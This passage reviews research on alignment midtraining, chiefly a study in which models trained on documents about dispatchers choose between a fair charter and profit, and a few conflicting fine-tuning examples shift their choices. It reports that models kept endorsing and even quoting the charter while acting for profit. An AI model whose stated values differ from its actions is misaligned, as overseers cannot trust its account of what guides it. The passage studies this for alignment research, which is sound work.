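Evidence on whether these effects survive later training is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained on documents about Claude's constitution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the resulting improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects of Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents tended to disappear after training on reasoning. Documents about aligned AI also made no substantial difference on OpenAI's more realistic tests.

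Baines and colleagues investigated when midtraining fails. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter of fair rules that ignore cost, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, others on documents about dispatchers who seek profit. All of them then learned the task by SFT from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

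When the researchers later made the motives conflict, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favored the opposite motive, the rates fell to 13% for the charter and 46% for profit.

The result is less strange than it sounds, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well and gave the model no reason to prefer either. The 164 were the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive to follow, and they all supported the same one. A preference dataset could work similarly if only a few of its pairs had a wide value gap. However, Baines and colleagues used SFT and reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that DPO would need equally few examples.

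The experiment also complicates the theory of elasticity. The midtraining documents ran to 190 million word pieces, thousands of times more than the conflicting examples, yet the models largely followed the conflicting examples. Recent, unambiguous data mattered more here than volume. A return to a preference from pretraining cannot explain the result, because the models moved toward profit in one case and toward the charter in the other.

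The conflicting examples may have changed how much the charter's rules affected the model's choices relative to price, without removing their influence. Before those examples, the model followed the charter at almost any price. Afterwards, it chose the charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive.

Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviours that its examples don't cover. A second experiment trained models on text about an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on four of those rules. As fine-tuning went on, the models used the other four less often. In the charter experiment, midtraining helped with two rules that the fine-tuning examples left out, but the largest model still followed them only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without midtraining. Most of these results come from a single run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect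 that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

In conversation, the model given the conflicting examples could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Its choices had changed, but the values it expressed had not, which is the reverse of what the surface-only claim predicts. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a reasoning model, which sometimes quoted the charter word for word while working out which crew to send, then sent the profitable one.
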